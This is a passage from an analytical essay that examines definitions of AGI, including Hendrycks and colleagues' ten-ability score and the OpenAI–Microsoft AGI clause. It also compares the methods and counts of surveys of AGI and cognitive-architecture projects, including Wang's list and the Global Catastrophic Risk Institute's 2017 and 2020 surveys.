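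- **Science (2 points).** A system earns one point if it would get the top mark in physics, chemistry or biology on Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of high school. It earns both points if it would do so in two of the subjects. The third adds nothing, because the aim is to check for a reasonable knowledge of science rather than knowledge of every subject.
- **Induction (4 points).** The system solves Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. Below the human median it gets nothing, from the median up to the 90th percentile it gets one point, and from there on it gets two. It does this once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions. The authors keep their puzzles private.
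- **Remembering a story (1 point).** The system reads a new 3,000-word story and then has 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In a fresh session, without external tools, it answers questions about the plot and characters.

Anyone can do the grading by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and often name a benchmark, but they usually treat a good benchmark result as necessary but not sufficient. They also advise graders to reword questions, since companies sometimes train their models on material very similar to the tests. Graders can switch to better tests as they appear, which should help the definition outlast a fixed set of questions.

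The definition is much more precise than the one in OpenAI's charter, but two graders can still give the same system different scores. The authors accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement was reasonable.

### An average, a minimum or a product

A system that gets full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth, long-term memory storage, would score 90%, because each ability is worth 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues use a system like this as a warning about their own score. They write that, despite its 90%, it would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do.

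Other ways of combining the ten scores penalize the gap more. One can take the lowest score, or multiply the scores together as fractions of full marks. The product falls quickly even for a system with no weak spot, so researchers usually take its tenth root, the geometric mean. The table applies all four rules to three imaginary systems.

| System | Average | Minimum | Product | Geometric mean |
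| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine abilities at 100%, memory storage at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine abilities at 100%, memory storage at 10% | 91% | 10% | 10% | 79% |
| All ten abilities at 90% | 90% | 90% | 35% | 90% |

With a pass mark of 90%, the system with no memory storage counts as AGI if we average its scores, but fails under every other rule. The system that scores 90% in everything passes under every rule except the plain product.

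But Hendrycks and colleagues set the pass mark at 100%, where it makes no difference whether scores are combined by average, minimum or product. No ability can score above 100%, so the average can reach 100% only if all ten abilities do, and then the minimum and the product are 100% too. The average can therefore mislead people about progress towards AGI, or about a system that someone has decided is close enough, but it can't cause a system to pass wrongly at the official mark.

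Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average as a measure of progress. It assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, whereas in people and in engineered systems a single weak part often limits the whole. Fourati uses a family of formulas with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On the first version's scores, this lowers GPT-5 from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

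GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces any zero with a millionth of full marks. Using a thousandth instead would give about 31%, and using a trillionth would give about 4%. Nobody can measure whether GPT-5's memory storage is a thousandth or a trillionth of a person's, so the 16% mostly reflects an arbitrary choice, and the combined 24% partly reflects it too.

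As evidence for the new measure, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on the visual puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which were about 18% and 10% for two versions of the model. This is weak support because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and there is no reason to expect it to match a percentage on a different scale.

The argument about bottlenecks is better. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. Someone who thinks poor memory is the system's main limitation will find the larger jump more realistic. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, since they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They address this by publishing all ten scores next to the total.

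### Objections to the weights, the theory and the tasks

"A Definition of AGI" gives all ten abilities the same weight but acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. Moderate changes to the weights do not change GPT-5's score much. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 51%. It would score 60% if speed did not count.

In people, reasoning tests predict performance on many other mental tests, which might justify giving reasoning extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all the abilities equally because this pattern may not hold for AI. But the same doubt applies to their list of abilities. Factor analysis picks up differences between people, so it barely reveals an ability that every healthy adult has to much the same degree, even if that ability is essential. A machine could lack it and still do well on all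 the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which many AI capabilities rise together as the computing power used for training increases. AI may therefore have a general factor of its own, but that wouldn't show that its abilities divide up in the same way as ours.

The paper also acknowledges that its tests leave out physical skills, use English examples that lean towards American culture, and sample only some fields of knowledge.

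Some of the tasks also fit poorly with the stated standard of a well-educated adult. Full marks for visual processing require the system to generate short videos, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which no person can do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that producing images differs for people and computers, but they include it because they consider turning ideas into new images critical to general intelligence. Full marks for induction require a score at the 90th percentile, and full marks for mathematics require competition-level algebra and geometry. They explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, not merely someone with a degree. An AI could therefore match a typical well-educated adult, and so be AGI by their one-sentence definition, while scoring well below 100%.

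People also disagree about whether workarounds should count. A language model can make up for poor long-term memory by rereading a long record of past work, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and switch off external tools in the memory tests. They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that last days or weeks. Someone who mainly wants to know what AI can do could reply that an effective workaround is as good as the ability. The case for excluding workarounds gets weaker as they become more reliable and need less computation.

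The authors insist on leaving money out of their definition because, they point out, narrow technologies such as the iPhone can be enormously profitable. They were arguing against a profit-based definition that OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly adopted.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, as part of a promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity. A mission statement can be vague. But in July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Willison (2026) observes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the parties need a more concrete definition once money depends on what counts as "pre-AGI".

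The 2019 contract's definition of AGI was almost identical to the charter's, and no more concrete. The contract became public as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a news item from The Verge, quotes the definition.

The contract made OpenAI's board the judge of whether the company had achieved AGI and allowed it to then cut off Microsoft's access to its technology. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the purpose was to keep a technology that might change the world out of the hands of a single profit-driven company. The board's decision would settle the question, but the wording was as vague as before. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune's (2025) report on OpenAI's later restructuring.

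In 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion, it and OpenAI added a second test called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits due to investors. The Information, a technology news site, reported that these came to about $100 billion for the earliest investors, including Microsoft. The Decoder gives Microsoft's own figure at the time as $92 billion. Microsoft had to approve how the board made this determination, so the board no longer had full discretion under this test.

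Although the threshold was a sum in dollars, the AI only had to be capable of generating the profits, so somebody would have had to forecast them. The forecast would have needed assumptions about prices, costs and competitors. The test dropped the charter's requirements for general intelligence, which were autonomy, breadth and a comparison with humans, so a sufficiently profitable narrow product could have passed. A general system could also have failed the test if several companies had equally good ones and competition kept profits down. The threshold depended on how much the investors were owed, which had nothing to do with AI. The Decoder notes that Microsoft's figure later rose, which made "Sufficient AGI" harder to reach.

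The companies' chief executives disagreed about AGI while they renegotiated the deal. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that it was near. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed such talk as hype and proposed a different test, growth of 10% a year in the world economy. Statisticians already measure growth, so Nadella's test would need no new judge. But it would measure how widely people had adopted AI as well as what AI could do, and it might not be met until years after AGI arrived.

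In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Much still depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

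Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 in any case, including models that came after AGI.

The panel addressed Microsoft's fear that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, since OpenAI could no longer decide alone. It did nothing to prevent a late declaration, because the panel would verify AGI only after OpenAI had declared it. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would sit on the panel or what test they would apply. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. The experts would presumably have faced the same question about "most economically valuable work" as the board, though with less of a stake in the answer.

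Aguilera Briones argues that anyone assessing a definition of AGI should ask who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it and who can revise it. The panel improved outside verification. But the definition was still a private agreement that the two companies could change whenever they both wanted to, and they changed it six months later.

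On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced terms that do not mention AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder reports that the clause is gone. The companies solved their problem by replacing AGI with dates, which are easy to agree on but don't measure anything about AI.

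### Achieving AGI and trying to build it

A survey author could not use either definition to decide which organisations are trying to build AGI. The ten-ability score applies to systems, and the clause applied to OpenAI's systems and their results, but the author has to judge organisations' efforts.

A survey that listed every organisation whose best system scored above 50% would not reliably identify those trying to build AGI. A new laboratory that had released nothing would have no score. A small academic group might work for decades on a design for a general mind and never score much above zero. A company that trained a broad model only to sell office software could qualify even if nobody there cared about AGI. OpenAI would stay on the list even if it gave up its mission, because GPT-5 would still score 57%.

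If the survey author instead counted every organisation working on any of the ten abilities, the count would include any company that makes speech recognition software. Hendrycks and colleagues connect several current projects to their list. They link spatial memory to World Labs, the start-up of the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, and the understanding of everyday physics to Meta's work on "world models". But working on one ability does not show that an organisation is trying to build a system with all ten.

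The profit test would be even less useful for a survey of AGI efforts. It would leave out everyone until some company had a system that could earn around $100 billion, and the survey is most useful before that happens.

OpenAI and Microsoft did need a rule that covered attempts to build AGI, because their old contract reportedly barred Microsoft from developing its own until 2030. Enforcing that would mean telling AGI research apart from ordinary AI research long before any system outperformed humans at most work, and the definition of AGI is little help with this. Fortune (2025) describes a more practical limit in the same contract, a cap on the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. A company can check its planned computing power before training starts, without knowing what the model will be able to do. Some laws on advanced AI use similar thresholds. But computing power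 is only a rough proxy for AGI research. The cap would have blocked a very large model with a narrow purpose, and it would have allowed a small team to pursue AGI with a clever idea that needed less computing power.

A definition of AGI still matters to a survey because it determines what the organisations must be aiming at. A company that wants robots to do most factory, farm and building work might be aiming at AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, but not necessarily as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, since they leave out physical skills. The survey author then needs evidence of the aim, such as a public statement, a research plan or a team set up for the purpose.

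Evidence of that kind can change much faster than the technology. The agreement of 28 October 2025 left Microsoft free to pursue AGI on its own. Nine days later, Fortune reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the company's consumer AI unit, had announced a new MAI Superintelligence Team. A survey based on stated aims might well have left Microsoft out in October and included it in November, although its models can hardly have changed much in between. To include it, whoever compiled the survey would also have had to decide that a team that says it is building "superintelligence" counts as an AGI project.

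## Lists drawn up by AGI and cognitive-architecture researchers

AGI researchers began listing one another's systems before most large companies took an interest in the term. They mostly wanted to compare designs, so they had little reason to count organisations or ask which might succeed first. Newcomers still learn about the field through these lists. For example, the AGI Society's *General Introductions* page recommends Goertzel's 2014 review, Pei Wang's online introduction and a comparative table of cognitive architectures.

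### Reviews that compare designs

Developers of cognitive architectures filled in the comparative table themselves. Alexei Samsonovich reviewed the version online on 20 September 2010, which had 26 architectures. Pei Wang contributed the entry on NARS, and Ben Goertzel contributed the one on CogPrime, the AGI design behind OpenCog. Samsonovich also contributed an entry.

Developers know their own systems best, but this method misses any team that doesn't respond, and it lets contributors decide what counts as a cognitive architecture. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, give the example of Pogamut, a framework for building software agents. John Laird, who contributed the Soar entry, has argued that such frameworks are not cognitive architectures, but Pogamut's developers consider it one, and it is in the table. The table also has separate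 entries for Soar and biSoar, an extension that adds reasoning with diagrams, so the number 26 depends on what one treats as a separate architecture.

Goertzel's 2014 review covers a "diverse community" of researchers and describes a spectrum of designs, so another system similar to those already included would add little. Symbolic designs manipulate explicit facts and rules. Emergentist designs rely on intelligence emerging from networks of simple parts, and hybrid designs combine the two. Universalist researchers start from a mathematically ideal agent, such as AIXI, and look for practical approximations.

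In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the introduction to their book on AGI, Pennachin and Goertzel say they want to present the most important ideas, not a comprehensive survey. They include artificial life, the attempt to evolve minds from simple simulated organisms, although they think it has so far remained a dream. Someone listing active projects would probably have left it out.

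### From 195 architectures to 84

Kotseruba and Tsotsos complained that most surveys covered the same dozen or so established architectures. To be more inclusive, they combined the surveys of the previous ten years with online catalogues and added some newer projects. Their 17 sources yielded 195 architectures. Nobody knows how many exist, but they cite an estimate of around 300, at least a third of them active.

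They then cut the list to a manageable size. To stay on it, an architecture had to meet these conditions:

- Its developers describe it as a cognitive, robotic or agent architecture.
- They have implemented it, though the code need not be public.
- It has mechanisms for perception, attention, action selection, memory and learning.
- Several peer-reviewed papers describe it.
- It has at least one practical application that goes beyond a simple illustration.

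Kotseruba and Tsotsos relaxed some of these conditions for the most recent architectures. They kept 84 architectures in all, of which 49 were still active. To count as active, a project needed a new paper, a website update or a change to its code within the past year.

If the estimate of 300 is about right, at least 100 architectures were active, and the survey includes at most half of them. The missing architectures are probably younger and more obscure on average, since papers and practical applications take years to produce. The 84 projects were about 15 years old on average.

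Kotseruba and Tsotsos also left out some whole categories. They excluded philosophical theories such as Marvin Minsky's "Society of Mind", but kept working systems influenced by such theories. They excluded large-scale brain models because these work at too low a level to compare with the rest. They also excluded deep learning, including the work of DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, because they thought it mainly solved practical problems and did not amount to a unified model of intelligence.

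These choices were reasonable for a survey of cognitive architectures, but they would leave a survey of AGI efforts badly incomplete. They would exclude the four largest projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues found in 2020: Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project because they model brains, and DeepMind and OpenAI because they rely on deep learning.

### Modelling a mind and building one

Kotseruba and Tsotsos say that only a small number of cognitive architectures are explicitly meant to achieve AGI, and they name seven: Soar, ACT-R, NARS, LIDA, SiMA, Sigma and CogPrime. Many of the others focus on a narrow area, such as attention (ARCADIA) or emotion (CELTS). A few were built for a single application, such as ARDIS for inspecting industrial surfaces and MusiCog for interpreting and composing music.

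Even an architecture that covers the whole mind may be a scientific theory rather than an attempt to build a capable machine. Langley's *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* (2017) describes the field as an attempt to develop unified theories of the mind, with different aims and methods from other AI research. The two aims can conflict because, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos explain, a system built to think like a person should make the errors that people make in similar situations. An accurate model of how schoolchildren multiply would sometimes fail to carry a digit, an error that an AGI developer would want to eliminate.

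Modelling the human mind is related to building AGI, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos write that it will bring human-level AI closer. But if that were enough to count as an AGI effort, a survey of such efforts would have to include a good deal of psychology and neuroscience.

An attempt at AGI does not have to use a cognitive architecture. AIXI, for example, lacks the separate parts for attention and memory that an architecture usually has.

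### Thirteen representative projects

Wang's introduction to AGI, last updated in February 2026, includes a list of projects chosen to represent current research. Each has to pass three tests, and Wang gives examples of what they exclude:

| Test | Left out |
| --- | --- |
| It is clearly oriented to AGI | IBM's question-answering system Watson; DeepMind's AlphaGo |
| It is still very active | Rodney Brooks's robot project Cog; John Pollock's reasoning system OSCAR |
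| It has ample publications on technical details | Many recent AGI projects, which Wang does not name |

Thirteen projects pass. Seven of them were already in the catalogue that Samsonovich reviewed in 2010, two under other names:

| Project | What it is | In the 2010 catalogue? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACT-R | A theory of human thinking in the form of software | Yes |
| AERA | Agents that start with very little code and build models of cause and effect | No |
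| AIXI | A mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent | No |
| ChatGPT | A large language model | No |
| Cyc | A huge hand-written store of common-sense knowledge | No |
| HTM | A model of cells in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer | Yes |
| LIDA | A broad theory of the mind, with modules that work in repeated cycles | Yes |
| MicroPsi | Agents with emotions and motives as well as reasoning | No |
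| NARS | A reasoning system designed to work with too little knowledge and computing power | Yes |
| OpenCog | A shared software platform and a design for AGI | Yes, as CogPrime |
| Sigma | An architecture for virtual humans that combines symbols with probabilities | No |
| SNePS | Agents that reason in logic and use human language | Yes, as GLAIR |
| Soar | An architecture meant to approximate complete rationality | Yes |

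The test of being "clearly oriented to AGI" depends heavily on judgement. Wang and Goertzel consider the precise definition of AGI part of what the field studies, so it is not surprising that Wang doesn't apply a fixed one. He does describe two features that set AGI research apart: it treats intelligence as general-purpose, and it studies the mind as a whole rather than one function at a time. He also says that he organised the page according to his own judgement, while trying to avoid personal bias. (NARS is his own project.)

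Other researchers in the field have judged some of the same projects differently. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that Cyc had soon "deviated from a pure AGI direction" and that Soar had once seemed to aim at human-level AGI but had retreated into testing theories of cognition in limited domains. About a decade later, Kotseruba and Tsotsos counted Soar among the few architectures that explicitly pursue AGI, but wrote that no claims about general intelligence are made for Cyc. Wang includes both, and quotes a description of Cyc according to which a "general AI system" would need vast amounts of common-sense knowledge.

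Some of this may reflect real changes. Pennachin and Goertzel mention a new project, CognitiveCyc, that was meant to push Cyc towards AGI. A project that lasts for decades can drift away from its original aim and back again, and its founders, current staff and funders may disagree about what the aim is. This makes it hard to apply the word "clearly" to such projects.

Wang lists individual systems and designs. AlphaGo fails the first test because it only plays Go, although DeepMind, which made it, had AGI in its first business plan. A list of organisations would include DeepMind whether or not AlphaGo qualified, but Wang's list has no separate entry for the company.

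Nobody can implement AIXI, so it would fail a test that Kotseruba and Tsotsos applied. Wang says that an AGI project typically has a theory, a formal model and a computer implementation, but he doesn't require the implementation. AIXI's developers have proposed a version with limits on time and program length, which a computer could in principle run.

### One entry for every language model

Wang uses ChatGPT to represent all large language models because, he explains, they are similar enough at his level of description. His descriptions focus on each project's goal and technical approach. The choice makes sense for that purpose, since reading about ten companies that all train large neural networks on text would teach readers little about how AGI projects differ.

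But Wang lists some projects separately even though they look similar at this level. His table classifies projects by research aim and technical path, and it puts AERA, AIXI and NARS in one cell, OpenCog, Sigma and Soar in another, and ACT-R, LIDA and MicroPsi in a third. Wang says that projects in the same cell still differ considerably in their details. Developers of language models could say the same about their own projects. Wang presumably thinks those differences are smaller, which is plausible, but he doesn't give a rule for how different two projects must be to get separate entries.

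The choice makes a large difference to any count, even though the same people are working on AGI either way. Suppose ten companies train their own leading language models. If each had an entry, the list would grow from 13 entries to 22, and the share that are language models would rise from 8% to 45%. If Wang instead merged all the projects that share a cell, only seven entries would remain.

It also means that Wang's list can't show growth in the part of the field with most of the money, because he wouldn't need to change it however many new companies started training language models.

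### Secretive companies

Wang requires each project to have publications because he describes its technical path and recommends two publications on it. The requirement also screens out unsupported claims, since it is hard to write detailed papers about a design that doesn't exist.

The test doesn't distinguish secret projects from ones that lack substance. A well-funded company with 200 researchers and a new design for AGI that it keeps confidential would fail, while a small university group that publishes regularly could pass. That's the right result for deciding which ideas a student should read about, but leaving out the company could be a serious mistake for someone worried about a race to build AGI.

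Language-model companies largely avoid this problem because they share the entry for ChatGPT, which covers even a company that publishes nothing about its own model. One of the two publications Wang gives for that entry is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Whether the report contains ample technical detail is debatable, since it does not disclose the model's size or how OpenAI trained it, but there is a great deal of public research on language models in general. The test is therefore most likely to exclude companies that are both secretive and trying something new.

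Academic papers on cognitive architectures also often leave out implementation details, and only about a third of the 84 architectures that Kotseruba and Tsotsos kept have public source code. Their requirement of several peer-reviewed papers is stricter than Wang's in one respect, because a company's own reports would not satisfy it. It still doesn't guarantee that an outsider could rebuild the system.

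### How active is "very active"?

Wang keeps MicroPsi and SNePS on his list, although Fitzgerald and colleagues had judged both inactive by 2020. The other eleven entries all correspond to projects they considered active, if ChatGPT is matched with OpenAI. A blog post from the previous three years could be enough for them to count a project as active, so it would be odd for a project to fail that test and still be "very active".

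The most likely explanation for the disagreement seems to be that Wang does not recheck every entry when he updates the page. Some of the descriptions, which he takes from project websites, are out of date. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) presents a new version of OpenCog, rewritten mostly from the ground up, but Wang's entry still describes the older OpenCogPrime and experiments with virtual agents and a small humanoid robot. The entry for ChatGPT calls GPT-4 the "latest milestone" in OpenAI's work, although GPT-5 came out in 2025. It is also possible that both judgements are right and work on the two projects resumed after 2020, that the 2020 survey missed something, or that Wang counts continued use of a project's ideas as activity.

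Because of the old descriptions, "last updated in February 2026" is weak evidence that all thirteen projects were active then. But an old description doesn't prove that a project has stopped. OpenCog's is out of date because its developers kept working.

Wang has removed projects before, including Cog and OSCAR, so he does apply the activity test. But he doesn't give a time limit or say what counts as activity. Under the one-year rule that Kotseruba and Tsotsos used, a reader could quickly determine whether MicroPsi is active by looking for a recent paper or code change.

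### The case for a short list

In *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), Thórisson and Helgason chose nine systems instead of attempting an exhaustive review, partly for the breadth the systems had achieved and partly to show a range of approaches. They compared each one with an imaginary robot that has to explore unfamiliar places, from the Amazon forest to the craters of Mars, without special preparation. They used the comparison to assess how well each design would act in real time, manage limited resources, learn, and improve the way it learns.

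That kind of comparison is hard to make across 84 systems. Kotseruba and Tsotsos often could not tell whether an ability belonged to an architecture or only to one program built on it, so they listed every ability anyone had demonstrated. This makes some architectures look more capable than they are. Covering more architectures would have made the problem worse, since most of the 195 they found had only brief mentions in online catalogues.

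A short list that compares ideas can reasonably include a project because it is instructive, even if no one still works on it or it is not presented as a cognitive architecture. Thórisson and Helgason, for example, review OSCAR, which Wang has since dropped as inactive, and AKIRA, a framework that, according to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, is explicitly not presented as a cognitive architecture.

Researchers who draw up short lists may keep choosing the same famous systems. ACT-R, Soar and LIDA appear in most of the sources that Kotseruba and Tsotsos consulted, and all three are on Wang's list. If every survey starts from the previous ones, a project can remain "representative" mainly because earlier surveys listed it, while a better example goes unnoticed.

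This is a small drawback for someone learning about the field, who will probably find thirteen well-chosen projects more useful than a few hundred names. But a list chosen for variety gives rare approaches as much space as common ones, so its proportions don't show how common each approach is. For example, Wang's list doesn't show that one AGI project in thirteen uses a language model. A project's absence also doesn't show that it isn't a serious attempt at AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues were writing partly for policymakers, who also need to know about projects that nobody found instructive.

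## The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveys of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to human civilisation, has published two surveys that tried to list every active AGI project. Baum (2017), the institute's executive director, counted 45 projects in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020), a team that included Baum, counted 72. Most of the increase came from better searching, and the extra projects changed some of the conclusions.

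Researchers had been writing about the risks of AGI for years before the first survey. But most of that work had little connection to what AGI developers were doing, according to the institute's *November Newsletter*, posted by de Neufville in 2017. Both surveys therefore record seven facts about each project that matter more to policymakers than to engineers: type of institution, country, size, stated goals, attention to safety, military connections, and whether the project publishes its source code.

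### Who counts as an AGI project

Both surveys define AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. The 2020 survey included projects working towards such a system. A project qualified if it identified itself as an AGI project or did research to build something "considered to be AGI, human-level intelligence, or superintelligence".

The second route lets in projects that never use the term AGI, such as a university group that wants to reproduce human thought in software. The wording doesn't specify who has to consider the result AGI, but in practice Fitzgerald and colleagues decided.

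The first route required more than a claim to work on AGI. The 2020 survey excluded 39 candidates that claimed to focus on AGI or something related but showed little or no sign of doing AGI research. Most were small companies with profiles on Crunchbase, a database of companies, or GitHub, a code-sharing website. The survey suggests that some of them used words like "superintelligence" to attract attention. Including all 39 would have raised the total from 72 to 111, an increase larger than the difference between the 2017 and 2020 counts.

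A project also had to be active, which meant a visible update between 2018 and 2020 (2015 to 2017 for the 2017 figures). The update did not have to show progress on AGI, because a company might do its research in private. This fits poorly with the treatment of the 39. A start-up that says it is building AGI, updates its website and reveals nothing else could be doing secret work that belongs on the list, or it could be making an empty claim. The authors admit that some of the 39 may be doing real work.

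They sorted every candidate into one of five categories:

| Category | What it contains | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active AGI projects | Projects working towards AGI at some point in 2018–2020 | 72 |
| Inactive AGI projects | Projects active in 2015–2017 but not since, where the authors had something new to record | 13 at most |
| Other notable projects | Other inactive projects, work on AGI safety or hardware, and some narrow AI groups | 69 |
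| Other projects | Projects that claim to work on AGI but show little activity | 39 |
| Not worth including | Everything else | Not reported |

The authors did not try to make the list of 69 "other notable projects" complete. They published the rejected candidates partly to show where they thought the boundary of AGI research lay. A reader who would draw the boundary elsewhere can move projects across it and get a new total.

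### Where the authors looked

Baum's sources for the first survey leaned towards academic research. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary lists 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings and two online lists of projects. He also ran keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar, drew on his own knowledge, and followed up leads from all of these.

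In 2020 the team started from Baum's list, read the newer issues and proceedings, and searched again. The new sources were Crunchbase, GitHub and suggestions from readers of the first survey. The team did most of the work between June and September, then showed a draft to colleagues who might know of projects they had missed.

### The rule on deep learning

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, is the technique behind today's language models. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out any project that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless the project explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. They give two reasons.

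The first reason is that there was too much deep learning to survey one project at a time. This is fair, since three authors with a few research assistants could not have written an entry for every deep-learning group in the world. But the survey should then claim less, because a lack of time is not evidence of whether the omitted groups were working towards AGI. The authors could also have examined a random sample of deep-learning groups and estimated how many were trying to build general systems.

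The second, weaker reason is that deep learning would have dominated the results, leaving the survey with the "unremarkable finding" that many people were working on it. If most of the people who might build AGI were using one technique, that would have been the survey's most important finding, however dull. The authors may have meant that thousands of groups with modest aims, such as reading X-rays, would have made the interesting cases hard to find. But a group that only reads X-rays is not working towards AGI, so the survey's ordinary rules would already have excluded it.

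The rule creates a double standard. A university group with a cognitive architecture could get onto the list without mentioning AGI, as long as the authors thought it was aiming for something like human-level intelligence, but a deep-learning laboratory with equally general aims would have to mention it. The rule also makes the count depend on how fashionable the term "AGI" is, because a laboratory could join the list by adding a sentence about AGI to its website without changing its research.

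The rule was easier to defend in 2020 than it is now, six years later, when the AI systems with the widest range of abilities are language models built with deep learning. Experts then disagreed about whether deep learning could ever lead to AGI, and the 2020 survey cites people on both sides. Baum (2020), *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, reviews a book by the sociologist Harry Collins, who argued that deep learning could never master human language. Baum, who co-wrote the survey, thought the argument was "probably correct", though he added that it was beyond his expertise to say which cognitive skills matter most for AI.

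The rule harmed the survey less than it might have, because DeepMind and OpenAI both said they wanted to build AGI and so stayed on the list. It would have excluded any large laboratory that trained broad models but avoided the term. In hindsight, the report's most important caveat is its warning that if AGI can come from deep learning, the field "would look substantially different" from the one it describes, with major consequences for policy.

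### From 45 projects to 72

Of the 45 projects on the 2017 list, 33 were still active in 2020 and 12 had stopped. The 2020 survey adds 39 projects to those 33, for a total of 72. Only 15 of the 39 had started since 2017. The other 24 were already active in 2017, but Baum had missed them.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also found one project, BasicAI, that had been active in 2017 and had since stopped. They could then revise the figure for 2017:

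| Step | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| Original 2017 list | 45 |
| Missed in 2017 and still active in 2020 | +24 |
| Missed in 2017 and inactive by 2020 | +1 |
| **Revised total for 2017** | **70** |
| Stopped by 2020 | −13 |
| Started after 2017 | +15 |
| **Total for 2020** | **72** |

The count rose by 27 between the two reports. Of that increase, 25 came from filling gaps in the 2017 list and two came from growth in the field.

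New search methods explain most of the new names. The authors found 14 of the 39 through Crunchbase, 11 through GitHub and one through a reader's suggestion. Without these 26 they would have had 13 new projects and a total of 46, one more than in 2017. (The true figure for the old methods might be slightly higher, since a web search could also have turned up some of the projects that the authors found on Crunchbase or GitHub.)

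The revised figure of 70 projects for 2017 is probably still too low, because the 2020 search likely missed many projects that had already stopped. Of Baum's original 45 projects, 12 (27%) had stopped by 2020, compared with only one of the 25 that the later search added. The added projects were mostly small, and small projects are unlikely to be so much more durable than large ones.

The 2020 survey suggests that it probably missed few projects that had ended, because profiles on Crunchbase and GitHub tend to stay online afterward. But if the projects missed in 2017 stopped at the same rate as the original 45, the 24 survivors would imply about 33 missed projects rather than 25, and a 2017 total of about 78.

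The 2020 figure is also too low, because it leaves out projects that had no public presence yet. Six projects active in 2017 became public only later, perhaps because they had been in "stealth mode", and the authors infer that about six were similarly invisible in 2020. Adding them brings the 2020 total to 78 as well. Both corrections are rough, and the exact match between the two totals is a coincidence, but they support the authors' view that the field hardly changed in size over those three years.

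### How the search changed the picture

The 2020 survey also coded all the 2017 projects by the 2020 rules, which makes it possible to separate the effect of searching from the effect of time. The first two columns of figures in the table below describe the same year and differ only in which projects were known.

| Type of institution | 2017, original list of 45 | 2017, enlarged list of 70 | 2020, list of 72 |
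| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Academic | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 7 |

("Private corporation" here means a for-profit company that does not issue shares to the public. The columns add up to slightly more than the number of projects because a few projects have two types of institution.)

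Academic projects outnumber private corporations by almost two to one on the original list, but private corporations outnumber academic projects 32 to 21 on the enlarged list for the same year. Of the 25 projects that the later search added, 21 were private corporations and one was academic.

Some of this is to be expected from searching a database of companies. All 14 projects from Crunchbase are private corporations. But Crunchbase and GitHub don't explain all of it, because ten of the new companies came from other sources. Without the companies from those two websites, the 2020 list still has 20 private corporations and at most 15 academic projects.

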